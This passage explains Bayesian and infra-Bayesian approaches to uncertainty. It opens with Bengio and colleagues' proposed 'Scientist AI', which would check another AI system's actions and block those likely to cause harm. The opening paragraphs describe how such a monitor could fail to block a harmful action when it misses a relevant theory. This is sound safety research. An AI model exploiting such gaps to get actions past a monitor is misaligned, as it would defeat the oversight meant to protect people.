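*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a system that doesn't act. This "Scientist AI" would have one part that generates theories to explain the data and another that uses these theories to answer questions. The system would give simpler theories a higher prior probability and approximate the Bayesian probability of each theory given the data. It could be used to check another AI system's actions and block any that were too likely to cause harm.

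Averaging over theories makes such a check more cautious than relying on the most probable one. Suppose a theory with 90% probability implies that an action is harmless, and a rival with 10% probability implies that it has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. The overall probability of disaster is 5%. If the limit is 1%, the Scientist AI blocks the action, whereas a system that used only the most probable theory would allow it.

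In this example, an approximation could fail if the system never finds the rival theory, because it would then calculate a probability of zero and allow the action. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the system closer to the correct Bayesian answer. This is a reasonable hope for a computable prior, but if the prior were M, the system could never tell in general whether an undiscovered theory would change its answer.

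In practice, a neural network would have to estimate the probabilities quickly, so Li and Teng's result also matters here. The network could be accurate on average but wrong about the rare actions that cause disasters. Training it on many examples of dangerous situations would help if the developers could foresee those situations. A system doesn't need a universal prior to follow the main idea, which is that it should report its uncertainty across theories and not act on one guess. It would need one to be assured that it had considered every relevant theory, and no computable system can have that assurance in full.

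### Using sets of distributions

The last two proposals work best if the truth is among the agent's hypotheses. In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism, a theory that weakens this requirement. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open.

Suppose an agent earns a point for each bit it guesses correctly. An opponent chooses every odd-numbered bit, and each even-numbered bit repeats the one before it. The opponent has a copy of the agent's program but can't predict the agent's coin tosses.

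An infra-Bayesian agent can have the hypothesis that even-numbered bits repeat and odd-numbered bits could be anything. This hypothesis is the set of all distributions in which the even-numbered bits are certain to repeat. The agent scores each plan by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set for that plan, and chooses the plan with the highest score.

- If it guesses 0 on an odd-numbered bit, the worst case is that the bit is certain to be 1, so the guess is worth 0.
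- If it guesses 1, the worst case is that the bit is certain to be 0, so this is also worth 0.
- If it tosses a fair coin, it has a 1/2 chance of being right whatever the bit is, so this is worth 1/2.

The agent therefore tosses a coin on odd-numbered bits and copies the previous bit on even-numbered ones. It can expect at least 3/4 of a point per bit, however the opponent plays.

A Bayesian with a single computable prior may learn the repetition just as well. But on odd-numbered bits, as in matching pennies, the opponent can always choose the value she doesn't guess unless her beliefs are perfectly balanced, so she gets only half of all the bits right. The worst-case rule gives the infra-Bayesian agent a reason to toss a coin to guess these bits.

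The opponent's choices may follow a process that the agent can't describe, or even an uncomputable one. The agent only needs one of its sets to contain the process that generates the data, so it doesn't need a grain of truth about the opponent's choices.

An agent usually doesn't know which set is right and has to learn it. Theorists measure how well it learns by its regret, which is how far its total reward falls short of what it could have guaranteed if it had known the right set from the start. For example, if the regret after T bits is √T, the agent falls short by 1,000 points over the first million bits, an average of 0.001 per bit.

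*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) proves general bounds of this kind. The upper and lower bounds don't match, but together they determine which collections of hypotheses an agent can learn with regret that grows no faster than T raised to some fixed power below 1. In one of the paper's examples, each hypothesis includes a single recommended action for each situation. The only constraint is a minimum for the expected value of that action's reward plus a score for the next situation, and anything can happen after other actions. An agent could use such a hypothesis without a full description of its world. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares agents of this type with ordinary reinforcement learners.

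This approach has drawbacks. If 90% of the odd-numbered bits are 1s and no opponent is involved, an agent that considers only the repetition hypothesis will keep tossing coins and score 0.75 per bit, while one that learned the frequency would score 0.95. The first agent could do as well if it also had a hypothesis about the frequency, so its designers still have to choose which hypotheses to include. A set that allows everything doesn't help, because every action then has the same worst case.

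Updating is also more complicated. The worst distribution for a whole plan may not be the worst one after a particular observation. If the agent only conditioned every distribution on the observation and looked for the new worst case, it might abandon a plan that it had good reason to adopt. To prevent this, an infra-Bayesian agent keeps track of how likely each distribution made the observation, and of the reward the plan would have earned if something else had happened. The general regret bounds don't provide an efficient algorithm for any of this.

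Infra-Bayesian agents don't escape Putnam's argument either. Even an agent that tosses coins predicts at most about half the bits of its diagonal sequence correctly. The infra-Bayesian worst-case rule can still guarantee the agent about half a point per bit on that sequence, which a Bayesian who always guessed the likelier bit would not get.
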